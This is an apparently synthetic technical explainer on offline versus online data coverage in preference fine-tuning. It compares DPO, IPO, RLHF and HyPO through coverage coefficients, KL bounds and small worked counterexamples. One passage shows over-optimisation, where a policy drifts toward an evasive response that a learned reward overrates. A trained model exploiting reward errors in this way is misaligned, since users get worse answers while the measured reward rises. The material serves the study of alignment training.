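# Data coverage in preference fine-tuning: when offline comparisons suffice and when online data is needed

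## Preference data, the training objective and the meaning of coverage

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The developer shows annotators (people or another model) two responses to the same prompt, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to favour responses like the preferred ones. By this stage the model has usually gone through pretraining on a very large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so it can already write fluent replies and the comparisons are used to select among them.

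Offline training uses only comparisons from a dataset collected before training begins. Online training also uses responses that the model generates during training. Offline training is simpler and cheaper, but the model may drift towards responses unlike any in the dataset, where there are no comparisons to correct it. Coverage measures how well the sampled responses represent those that the trained model, or the best achievable model, would produce.

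### From comparisons to rewards

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). Theorists treat the model as this distribution over responses and call it a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Here one complete response counts as one action. Song, Swamy and colleagues call this a reasonable simplification in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), because only the text so far changes during generation, and that change is fully predictable once the next piece is chosen.

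To build a preference dataset, the developer takes a prompt x, draws two responses independently from a sampling distribution μ, and asks an annotator to choose. The usual model of the annotator is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden numerical reward r\*(x, y), and that only the gap between two rewards affects the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r\*(x, y₁) − r\*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

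If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it an 88% chance.

Because only gaps matter, comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of the rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change the choice probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that such shifts are harmless for training, since two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same best policy. Other consequences of the model are less benign. It rules out preference cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also can't represent certainty with finite rewards, because the reward gap must be infinite if one response always wins.

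### The objective and its solution

The model before preference fine-tuning is the reference policy, π_ref. Training should raise the expected reward without moving the model too far from this starting point, and the standard objective combines the two aims:

J(π) = E[r\*(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the responses on which the learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

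This divergence, with the trained policy first, is the reverse KL. Estimating it requires samples from the model being trained, whereas estimating the forward KL, which swaps the two policies, requires samples only from the reference policy. Song and colleagues base much of their argument on this difference.

The objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r\*(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r\*(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best one because the objective for each prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*.

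The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. If one response earns one reward point more than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 0.2. A small β therefore permits very large departures from the reference. But a response with exactly zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

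### Fitting a reward model or fitting the policy

In practice nobody has r\*, only a finite set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles this in two steps. First, the developer trains a reward model r on the comparisons by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the winning response in a pair and y_l the losing one. Then the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Each response earns its learned reward minus β times log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so the penalty enters through the same samples. The developer has to run several models at once and generate text throughout training.

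Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

r\*(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model uses nothing except such differences. Putting the policy under training in place of π\* gives the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

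−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as a reward and is called the implicit reward. Minimising the loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. Both probabilities can fall during training, provided the loser's falls by a larger factor, and Song and colleagues cite several papers that observed this. Only responses in the dataset enter the loss, but the probabilities of all other responses also change, partly because the network generalises and partly because probabilities must sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF, which is correct at the exact solution but much less certain when the fit contains errors.

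Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to the step from preferences to rewards. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry reward gap between them is infinite, and the best policy gives the loser zero probability however large β is. A small dataset can create this situation by chance, since a response with a true win rate of 80% will win all of three comparisons about half the time. The paper suggests that RLHF is more robust here because reward models in practice underfit such data, which keeps their scores finite.

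Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward by the probability that a response beats a random draw from μ. That quantity lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty always has some force. Its best policy, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes it out, is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(E[p(y beats y′)]/β), with y′ drawn from μ. The training loss is a squared error:

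( log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )².

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one always beats the other, their probabilities of beating a response sampled from μ differ by one half. With β set to 1, IPO's best policy therefore gives the winner e^0.5 = 1.65 times the loser's probability, a split of 62% to 38%. The Bradley-Terry objective would give the winner 100%.

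IPO also gives the sampling distribution a different role. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO for its analysis because the formula separates the effects of μ and π_ref. μ determines which responses each response is compared against, and π_ref is the policy that the trained policy must stay near. Changing μ can therefore change IPO's best policy. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy for RLHF and DPO does not depend on μ. In that case, μ affects only how accurately the best policy can be estimated from a finite dataset, and an accurate estimate requires the data to contain the right responses.

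### Whose responses, and what training does with them

Preference fine-tuning involves three distributions: the sampling distribution μ that produced the compared responses, the reference policy π_ref, and the trained policy π. Papers often set μ equal to π_ref. The DPO procedure of Rafailov and colleagues samples both responses in every pair from π_ref, but they note that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from another model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference on the winning responses to reduce the mismatch between μ and π_ref. Even a dataset sampled from π_ref can lack responses that π_ref rarely produces.

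The third distribution changes during training, and the terms for this are easy to confuse. Offline training uses only a dataset fixed in advance, while online training uses responses generated during training. On-policy is a narrower term for responses that come from the current version of the model, so answers from an earlier checkpoint are online data but no longer on-policy. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes who generated the responses from whether data collection continues during learning.

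Online methods also differ in how they use the new responses, which affects how much information they gain. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) applies the DPO loss to fixed comparisons and uses new, unlabelled responses only to estimate the reverse KL penalty. RLHF scores its new responses with the learned reward model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of on-policy DPO in which the current model writes both responses in each pair, an annotator compares them, and the model is trained on the new batch with the DPO loss before the next round starts.

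| Method | Source of preference labels | Use of the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | Fixed dataset | None |
| HyPO | Fixed dataset | Unlabelled, to estimate the KL penalty |
| Standard RLHF | Fixed dataset | Scored by a learned reward model, and used for the KL penalty |
| On-policy DPO | New comparisons in every round | Compared by an annotator, then used for training |

Standard RLHF therefore samples responses online but can use exactly the same human comparisons as DPO. The sampled responses add no new evidence about what people prefer. When a response is unlike those in the dataset, the reward model extrapolates its score from the same comparisons. If RLHF outperforms DPO on a shared dataset, the advantage must come from how each method uses the data, so it is not evidence for the value of new labels.

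### How error grows when the distribution changes

A reward model that is accurate on its dataset may be inaccurate on the responses the trained policy produces. A short inequality limits the damage. Fix a prompt and let e(y) be the learned reward minus the true reward. Suppose the average of e(y)² over the data distribution μ is ε. For another policy π,

E_π[e²] = Σ π(y) e(y)² = Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · e(y)² ≤ C Σ μ(y) e(y)² = Cε,

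where C is the largest value of the density ratio π(y)/μ(y). C is a coverage coefficient, the factor by which error measured on the data can grow when measured on another policy's responses. Smaller is better. If π equals μ, C is 1. If π can produce a response that μ never does, C is infinite and the inequality is empty.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a brief answer, a detailed answer and an evasive one. The first two are equally good. The evasive one is worse, but it makes up only 1% of the responses in the data. About two in 100 compared pairs will include it, and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model will pick it over a better answer 27% of the time, so a reward model can easily overrate it. We now assume that the reference policy matches the data distribution, and apply the exact solution of the training objective to the learned rewards.

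| Response | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward | Trained share, β = 1 | Trained share, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 1 | 1 | 49.2% | 20.2% |
| Detailed | 49% | 1 | 1 | 48.2% | 19.8% |
| Evasive | 1% | 0 | 2 | 2.7% | 60.0% |

The learned reward's mean squared error on the data is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, which looks small. With β at 1, the trained policy stays close to the reference, the largest density ratio is 2.7, and the mean squared error on the policy's own responses is 0.11. With β at 0.2, the evasive answer rises from 1% of responses to 60%, the largest ratio is 60, and the error is 2.4. Average learned reward rises from 1.01 to 1.60 while average true reward falls from 0.99 to 0.40, a pattern called over-optimisation.

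The bound is exact here because all the error comes from the response whose share grew the most. The bound can also be very loose. If the same average error of 0.04 had come entirely from the brief answer, the error under the 20/20/60 policy would be only 0.016, but the bound would still be 2.4. Optimisation tends to produce the bad case, where the error comes from responses whose share grows, because a policy that maximises a learned reward moves towards whatever the reward model overrates.

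Getting from reward error to lost performance takes one more step, which Song and colleagues set out as a lemma. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the objective with the learned reward r̂ in place of r\*. Since π̂ does at least as well as π\* on the learned objective, and the KL terms cancel,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π\*[r\* − r̂] − E_π̂[r\* − r̂].

In the example with β at 0.2, the left side is 1.02 and the right side is 1.20. The right side involves both the best policy and the trained one, and errors on either policy's responses can hurt. Because the right side is a difference, any constant that the reward model adds to every response to a prompt drops out. Comparisons leave this constant undetermined. They do control the pairwise error, which is the squared error in the predicted reward gap between two responses, averaged over pairs from the data. A lemma that Song and colleagues take from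 earlier work shows that with N comparisons, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions.

Now the change of distribution applies to both members of a pair, so the density ratio for the pair is at most C × C. The squared error therefore grows by a factor of at most C², and after taking the square root, the performance loss is at most C times the root of the pairwise error. In the example, this bound is about 17, while the true loss is 1.02. Bounds of this type describe how the need for data grows as coverage worsens, but they are poor forecasts of the performance loss in a particular training run.

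### Which policies the data must cover

The argument comes from reinforcement learning. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) studied an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of states by repeated regression on sampled states. Regression controls the error under the sampling distribution, but the final policy may visit other states. To bound the error on the states the policy visits, they assumed a limit on how large the probability density of reaching a state in m steps, under any sequence of policies, can be relative to its density under the sampling distribution. They called this quantity concentrability. They credited a simpler one-step version to work by Munos in 2003. For squared errors, the one-step version gives the same factor of √C in the typical error as the inequality above.

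Their algorithm had access to more information than a fixed preference dataset provides, because it could query a simulator for the outcome of every action at a sampled state. But their setting was also harder in one respect, because errors could compound over many steps. Treating a whole response as one action reduces their chain of future states to a single ratio, π(y|x)/μ(y|x). We still need to specify which policies must have a bounded ratio.

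Global coverage, or all-policy concentrability, requires a bound for every policy in the class. If the class includes a policy that always gives the evasive answer, the global coefficient in the example is 1/0.01 = 100. The coefficient can be far larger for real text. A 100-token response in which each token has probability one half has probability 2^(−100), so covering a policy that always writes it requires a coefficient of about 10^30.

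KL-ball coverage requires a bound only over policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference. In the example, the policy trained with β at 0.2 lies 2.1 nats (units of KL with natural logarithms) from the reference, and the coefficient for a ball of that radius is 60. With β at 1, the distance is 0.01 nats and the coefficient is 2.7. Song and colleagues, who set μ equal to π_ref in this analysis, describe the condition as relatively new. They also note that the coefficient is finite for any finite radius but can grow exponentially with the radius. This is because KL averages the log ratio, so it can stay small even when the ratio is enormous on a response that the policy gives little probability. A policy within 2 nats of the reference can put a tenth of its probability on a response that is nearly half a billion times rarer under the reference.

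Single-policy coverage, or single-policy concentrability, requires a bound on the coefficient for only one target policy, usually the best one. In the example, the best policy almost never gives the evasive answer, and its coefficient is 1.01, which is almost perfect coverage. Training with β at 0.2 still produced a much worse policy because it overrated a response that the data barely contained. Methods that rely on single-policy coverage therefore usually add pessimism, which means scoring responses lower where the data leaves their quality uncertain. Song and colleagues cite Uehara and Sun (2021) and Zhan and colleagues (2022) among the efforts to relax global coverage in offline reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues (2023) for applying pessimism to preference data.

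For a fixed sampling distribution, the global coefficient is at least as large as the KL-ball coefficient, which is at least as large as the single-policy coefficient when the target lies inside the ball. In the example, the three values are 100, 60 and 1.01. A guarantee that requires only single-policy coverage therefore applies to more datasets than one that requires global coverage. Kim and colleagues note that if the compared responses came from a language model other than the reference policy, the relevant coefficient is the one with that model as the sampling distribution.

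### Coverage through features

All of these ratios treat responses as unrelated, so a response absent from the data is a complete unknown. Reward models generalise across responses, and feature coverage accounts for this. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers describing the response and w is an unknown list of weights. The data then has to vary in every feature direction needed to predict rewards, but it doesn't have to contain every response.

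In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data includes only the first two. With true weights of (1, 10), the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so the unseen response is the best. (The paper prints the weights as (10, 1), which would make the unseen response the worst and would contradict the paper's conclusion that training raises that response's probability.) Comparing the first two responses many times shows that the second is better by 4.5 points. The features change by the same amount from the second response to the third, so the third must be better by another 4.5 points. The comparisons therefore determine the unseen response's reward relative to the others, even though its density ratio is infinite.

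Notice that the comparisons never establish both weights. They fix the difference between them, 9, and that is enough because every gap between these three responses depends only on that difference. With pairwise data, the variation that matters is variation between responses to the same prompt. Kim and colleagues build this into their definition by using the centred covariance V(π), which measures how features vary around their average for each prompt under a policy π. It equals half the average squared difference between two independent responses, with the square taken as a matrix. Their coverage coefficient is the smallest C for which

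V(π) ≤ C · V(μ) in every feature direction.

If the data is split evenly between the first two responses and the target policy is uniform over all three, the coefficient is 8/3, even though the third response never appears in the data.

This coefficient is never larger than the largest density ratio between the same two policies. A policy's variance around its own average is no greater than its variance around any other point, including the data's average, so the bound follows from the change-of-distribution inequality. Neither feature coverage of all policies nor single-policy coverage by density ratio is generally stronger than the other. Data can vary in every useful direction and still omit the best response, as it does here, or consist almost entirely of the best response and vary too little for estimating how bad the alternatives are.

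Feature coverage depends on the features being adequate. If the third response also had a property the first two lacked, such as a factual error, and that property affected its reward, no number of comparisons between the first two would reveal the effect. We can check for this in a toy problem by inspecting the feature vectors, but a language model's features are internal to the network and change during training, so it is much harder to establish whether a dataset covers them.

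## Proofs that direct preference methods need broader coverage than reward-model training

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF can produce different policies when the data covers too little, even if both learn from the same comparisons and come from the same KL-penalised objective. In their analysis, DPO has no useful guarantee unless the data covers every policy in the class, while RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the reference. They also assume that RLHF's learned rewards stay within fixed limits, and most of the result depends on this assumption.

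### What the equivalence of DPO and RLHF requires

DPO recovers the best policy π\* if its implicit reward matches the true reward on every response, up to a constant for each prompt. This is a pointwise condition, and it includes responses that never appear in the data. Supervised learning from a finite sample gives something weaker, a small average error on the distribution that produced the sample. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward with the prompt's constant added back, the guarantee is

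E[(r̂(x, y) − r\*(x, y))²] ≤ ε, with y drawn from π_ref.

Errors on rare responses barely affect this kind of average. An error of 1,000 reward points on a response that the reference produces once in a billion samples adds only 0.001 to the average.

Song and colleagues assume that DPO meets this average guarantee and show that it can still fail. The assumption is generous to DPO, because comparisons reveal only reward gaps and the inequality above also requires the right constant for each prompt. They note that an earlier counterexample by Xu and colleagues relied on DPO making arbitrarily large reward errors and on one response winning every time, which a bounded reward can't produce.

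*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, DPO and RLHF both reach π\* if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains π\*. For the two methods to be equivalent, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also requires π\* to rank the preferred response above the rejected one. But with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, the DPO loss has a minimum at π\* whichever way π\* ranks the two responses, so this extra condition bears on whether π\* is a desirable target and has little to do with coverage.

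### A policy that the comparisons cannot rule out

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never produces the third. If the first response's true reward is log 3 (about 1.10) higher than the second's, the best policy gives them 75% and 25%. Another policy could have an implicit reward 0.1 lower for both of these responses.

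| Response | Reference | True reward | Best policy | Lowered implicit reward | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.75 | 0.305 | 0.679 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 | −0.793 | 0.226 |
| Third | 0 | any | 0 | unconstrained | 0.095 |

Lowering an implicit reward by 0.1 multiplies the response's probability by e^(−0.1), or 0.905. The first two probabilities now sum to 0.905, so the third response gets the remaining 0.095.

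The DPO loss on every pair is the same as under the best policy, because it depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, which is still 1.10. The average squared reward error is 0.01. But the reverse KL contains the term 0.095 × log(0.095/0), which is infinite, so the objective J is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove the general version by lowering both implicit rewards by √ε, which satisfies the average guarantee for any positive ε.

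More labels would not help, because every comparison is between the first two responses. Every policy of the form (0.75t, 0.25t, 1 − t), with t between 0 and 1, attains the lowest possible DPO loss. With t at 0.01, for example, the policy gives the third response 99% of the time.

IPO's loss also fixes only the ratio between the first two responses' probabilities, so even an exact minimiser with infinite data may put any share of the remaining probability on the third response. Song and colleagues conjecture that the argument extends to other offline methods that train directly on pairs.

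*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this version of the counterexample by definition. It sets the DPO objective to minus infinity for any policy that produces responses the reference never does, which excludes the policy in the table. Language models don't need this convention, because the softmax function that produces their probabilities never outputs an exact zero. A realistic version of the argument therefore has to use a very small probability instead of zero.

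### When the reference probability is tiny

Suppose the third response has a true reward of 0 and the reference policy gives it a probability of one in a billion. A dataset of a million pairs will almost certainly not contain it, since it appears on average once in every half a billion pairs. On any dataset without it, the policy (0.679, 0.226, 0.095) again has the same DPO loss as the best policy.

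The reverse KL is now finite, at 1.8 nats. It grows slowly as the third response becomes rarer, reaching 6.4 nats at a reference probability of 10^(−30), and becomes infinite only in the limit as that probability goes to zero. Even when the divergence is finite, the policy scores 1.66 below the best one on the objective, while the untrained reference scores only 0.14 below it. Training could therefore make the model much worse without any sign of it in the loss.

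Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) remark in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it is unclear whether DPO can output the policy in the counterexample. A simple calculation supports their doubt. Suppose each response has its own score, a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and plain gradient descent starts from the reference. Each comparison then raises the score of one of the first two responses and lowers the other by the same amount, while the third score never changes. Training ends with the three responses at probabilities of about 75%, 25% and 0.9 in a billion, which is nearly the best policy.

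A neural network's parameters affect many responses at once, so an update on the first two responses can also raise or lower the score of the third. The proposition shows that the comparisons can't distinguish a good policy from a terrible one. Which one training produces depends on the network and the optimiser, which the proof doesn't cover.

Song and colleagues also show that an offline method can fail to control the forward KL, even though estimating it requires samples only from the reference. In their construction, a response has reference probability 1/n⁴ and the implicit reward overrates it by n points. The average squared error is then 1/n², which shrinks as n grows, while the forward KL grows roughly as n/β. If n = 10, β = 0.1 and the true rewards are equal, the average squared error is 0.01 but the forward KL is about 91 nats, so the policy almost never produces the reference's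 usual responses.

### Global coverage is enough for DPO, if the policy can express the reward

Under global coverage with coefficient C_glo, DPO does have a guarantee:

J(π\*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo √ε).

The proof reuses the earlier bound for a learned reward, with C_glo as the coefficient. DPO has no separate reward model, but any policy that produces only responses the reference policy can produce is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. The argument therefore also applies to DPO.

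A softmax model with finitely many responses always has a finite C_glo, so only its size matters. In the one-in-a-billion example, C_glo is a billion, which gives a bound on performance loss of about 800,000, while the true loss is 1.66. Song and colleagues are therefore right that DPO needs global coverage for a guarantee, in the sense that the guarantee becomes worthless as C_glo grows.

Gopalan and colleagues argue that global coverage is not sufficient either. In their example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy is uniform, so the coverage coefficient is at most 3. The trained policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. If almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO increases θ because the first usually wins. This necessarily lowers the probability of the second response,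 which has the highest reward. With β at 1, that probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

This example does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that ε is small. No value of θ gives an implicit reward close to (2, 3, 1), so ε is not small here. The result also depends on the lopsided choice of pairs, since pairs drawn independently from the uniform reference would have pushed θ in the right direction. But the example shows a failure that broad coverage alone does not prevent. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit reward may be unable to match the true one. Two-stage RLHF avoids this failure if it learns the reward accurately, because it can then search for the best policy the model can express.

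### How bounded rewards protect RLHF

For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′. Practitioners often enforce such a limit by clipping or normalising rewards. It has an immediate consequence for the reverse KL. The reference policy is itself a candidate solution with zero divergence, so the policy that RLHF returns must do at least as well on the learned objective:

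E_π[r̂] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_π_ref[r̂].

Rearranging gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (E_π[r̂] − E_π_ref[r̂])/β ≤ 2R′/β.

The trained policy therefore lies in a KL ball of radius 2R′/β around the reference. If the true reward obeys the same limits, π\* lies in that ball too. The change-of-distribution argument then needs only the coefficient for the ball, C_KL, which never exceeds C_glo, and RLHF's performance loss is O(C_KL √ε). *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) later added a version of this condition for policies within a given forward KL.

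The KL ball is a looser description of RLHF than the bounded reward itself. The exact solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β)/Z, and Z is at least exp(−R′/β). The density ratio for any single response therefore cannot exceed

exp(2R′/β).

With R′ and β both equal to 1, this limit is 7.4. In the example above, RLHF could raise the third response's probability from one in a billion to at most 7.4 in a billion. The corresponding KL ball has a radius of 2 nats, and it contains the bad policy that puts 9.5% on the third response, because that policy's divergence is only 1.8 nats. The KL-ball coefficient is above 100 million, even though RLHF's own ratio can't exceed 7.4. Bounded rewards thus give RLHF a guarantee with coefficient exp(2R′/β), without any separate coverage assumption.

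But that coefficient grows quickly as β falls. With R′ at 1 and β at 0.1, it is e^20, or about 5 × 10^8. The trained policy can come close to this limit. If the reward model gives a one-in-a-billion response the maximum score of 1 and everything else −1, the trained policy produces that response 33% of the time, more than 300 million times its original rate. To guarantee a performance loss below 0.1 with a coefficient of e^20, the typical error in predicted reward gaps would have to be below 2 × 10^(−10). Because the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, this would take on the order of 10^19 comparisons, ignoring constants, so at this setting RLHF's bound is finite but gives no practical protection.

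Huang and colleagues make a related criticism, that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. They cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues in which, for policies linear in known features, the performance of both PPO and DPO depends on coverage of all policies. Song and colleagues' separation compares a counterexample for DPO with a sufficient condition for RLHF. Nobody in this exchange has proved that RLHF needs KL-ball coverage, which Song and colleagues list as an open question, though they conjecture that coverage of the best policy alone is not enough for RLHF.

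The guarantee also assumes that training finds the maximiser of the learned objective. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm on which PPO builds. It constructs a one-prompt problem in which the starting model produces the best response with probability at least 1/6. Even with exact gradients, and whatever the strength of the KL penalty, including zero, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there is exponential in 1/√ε. The best response first becomes exponentially rare while the average reward is still rising, and the gradient that should restore it almost vanishes. A stronger penalty would keep the policy near its starting point, but also too far from the maximum reward.

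This result weakens the performance bound, which is one half of the RLHF guarantee. The bound requires the policy to do as well as π\* on the learned objective, and any shortfall adds directly to the loss. The other half, the limit on the KL, requires only that the policy do at least as well as the reference on that objective, which imperfect training usually achieves.

### Bounded rewards or online sampling?

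RLHF's advantage in Song and colleagues' proof comes from the limit on the reward, although the paper's title emphasizes online data. They acknowledge that RLHF also fails on the counterexample if the reward model can output arbitrarily large values. If the reward model gives the third response an enormous score, RLHF will produce that response almost every time, however many responses the policy samples during training.

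Song and colleagues also consider an idealised form of DPO that first discards every policy whose reverse KL exceeds 2R′/β. They prove that it has the same kind of guarantee as RLHF, O(C_KL √ε), although it uses the same fixed comparisons as labels and has no separate reward model.

| Method | What limits the reverse KL | Samples from the trained policy | Guarantee under KL-ball coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
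| DPO | Nothing outside the data | None | No |
| DPO with excess-KL policies discarded | Explicit constraint | Needed only to check the constraint | Yes |
| RLHF, unbounded reward | Nothing that holds in advance | Scored by the reward model | No |
| RLHF, bounded reward | The limit on the reward | Scored by the reward model | Yes |

In a problem with three responses, one could check the constraint without sampling by adding up three terms. One can also draw from RLHF's exact solution without sampling from a trained policy, by drawing responses from the reference and accepting each with probability exp((r̂ − R′)/β) until one is accepted. Accepted responses follow the RLHF optimum exactly, though finding one may take hundreds of millions of attempts when β is small.

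Online sampling matters because language models have too many possible responses for either approach. A developer can clip a separate reward model's output with one line of code, and the limit applies to every response the model scores. DPO's implicit reward is a function of the policy's probabilities, and clipping it on the pairs in the dataset doesn't limit it on other responses. To limit it there, a developer has to find the responses that have become too probable. They can do this by sampling from the current policy, since a response that has become common will soon appear in the samples.

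RLHF does better in this analysis because it avoids responses that the preference data does not cover, including any good ones. It receives no new preference labels, and its exact solution gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference policy. The proof therefore does not rely on exploration, though some accounts attribute the separation to it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 survey, for example, says that online methods can discover high-reward regions that the data did not cover.

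### Extrapolation to responses outside the data

In the three-response counterexample, nothing connects the third response to the other two. If features connect them, the failure may disappear. In Song and colleagues' linear example, the reference policy is uniform, and three responses have evenly spaced features and rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The data compares only the first two.

The policy's log probabilities are linear in the same features, so they change by the same amount from the first response to the second as from the second to the third. Once the comparisons fix the ratio between the first two probabilities, the whole policy is determined, and DPO cannot misplace any probability. With β at 5, the trained probabilities are 11%, 26% and 64%.

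The second response wins 99% of its comparisons, yet its probability falls from 33% to 26%. The first response's probability falls too, which matches the joint fall that researchers had observed in language models trained with DPO. Song and colleagues argue that this can be the right outcome, even though the loss is supposed to favour winners, when the data contains only mediocre responses and the features point towards something better. Their argument requires adequate features, and a fall in both probabilities is equally consistent with the harmful drift in the earlier counterexample.

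They tested the idea in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They drew 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses, which excluded the best one, and checked that these 50 varied in all 16 dimensions. They then trained one policy with DPO and another by fitting a reward model and optimising the KL-penalised objective. In both cases, the average log probability of the preferred responses fell while that of the unseen best response rose. With full feature coverage and a correctly specified linear model, the two methods thus extrapolated in the same direction, and the difference in their coverage requirements had no visible effect.

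A second simulation removed the features. It used 500 responses with independent rewards drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. The training data consisted of 10,000 comparisons among the first 250 responses. DPO increased the average probability of the 250 unseen responses, although nothing in the data indicated whether they were good. Song and colleagues present this as the danger of training without generalisation.

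The second result is harder to interpret than the first. If each response has its own softmax score and the policy starts uniform, plain gradient descent on the DPO loss cannot raise the total probability of the unseen responses. Their scores stay fixed, while each update adds to one seen score and subtracts the same amount from another. The seen scores therefore spread apart around an unchanged average, which can only increase their combined weight in the softmax. The observed rise must come from something else in the set-up, such as the optimiser or the way the policy computes its probabilities. The result shows that the drift can happen, but not that missing coverage alone causes it.

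### Adding a KL penalty to DPO

Discarding every policy with a large KL is impossible for a language model, since nobody can enumerate the policies. HyPO, which adds unlabelled online samples to DPO, is a practical substitute. Song and colleagues start from the constrained problem: fit the comparisons as well as possible, subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β. They then replace the hard constraint with a penalty, so that training minimises

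DPO loss + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

R′ is unknown in practice, so the developer has to tune λ. For a neural network, the penalised problem only approximates the constrained one, and a given λ does not guarantee any particular limit on the KL.

Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs from the fixed dataset and compute the DPO loss.
2. Sample responses to prompts from the current policy, without labelling or scoring them.
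3. For each sampled response, compute log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and treat it as a fixed cost.
4. Update the model to reduce the DPO loss and to make high-cost responses less probable, with λ setting the balance.

In their implementation, the model writes two responses to each prompt, and each response's drift from the reference model serves as the baseline for the other's. Training then penalises the response that drifted further.

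The penalty repairs the earlier counterexample even when λ is very small. The DPO loss is constant along the family (0.75t, 0.25t, 1 − t), so any positive λ selects the member with the lowest reverse KL. If the third response has a reference probability of one in a billion, that member gives it about 1.1 in a billion. The penalty also works with finite samples, because a response with 9.5% probability under the policy appears in about one sample in ten, and its log ratio of 18 leads to an update that sharply lowers its probability. The hard constraint would have been less effective here, because the bad policy satisfies it when R′ and β are both 1.

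Song and colleagues contrast HyPO with methods that add a forward KL penalty to DPO. In the same example, the bad policy's forward KL is only 0.1 nats higher than the best policy's, while its reverse KL is about 1.6 nats higher. A forward penalty would therefore penalize the bad policy more, but it depends only on how much probability ordinary responses lost, not on how rare the new responses were.

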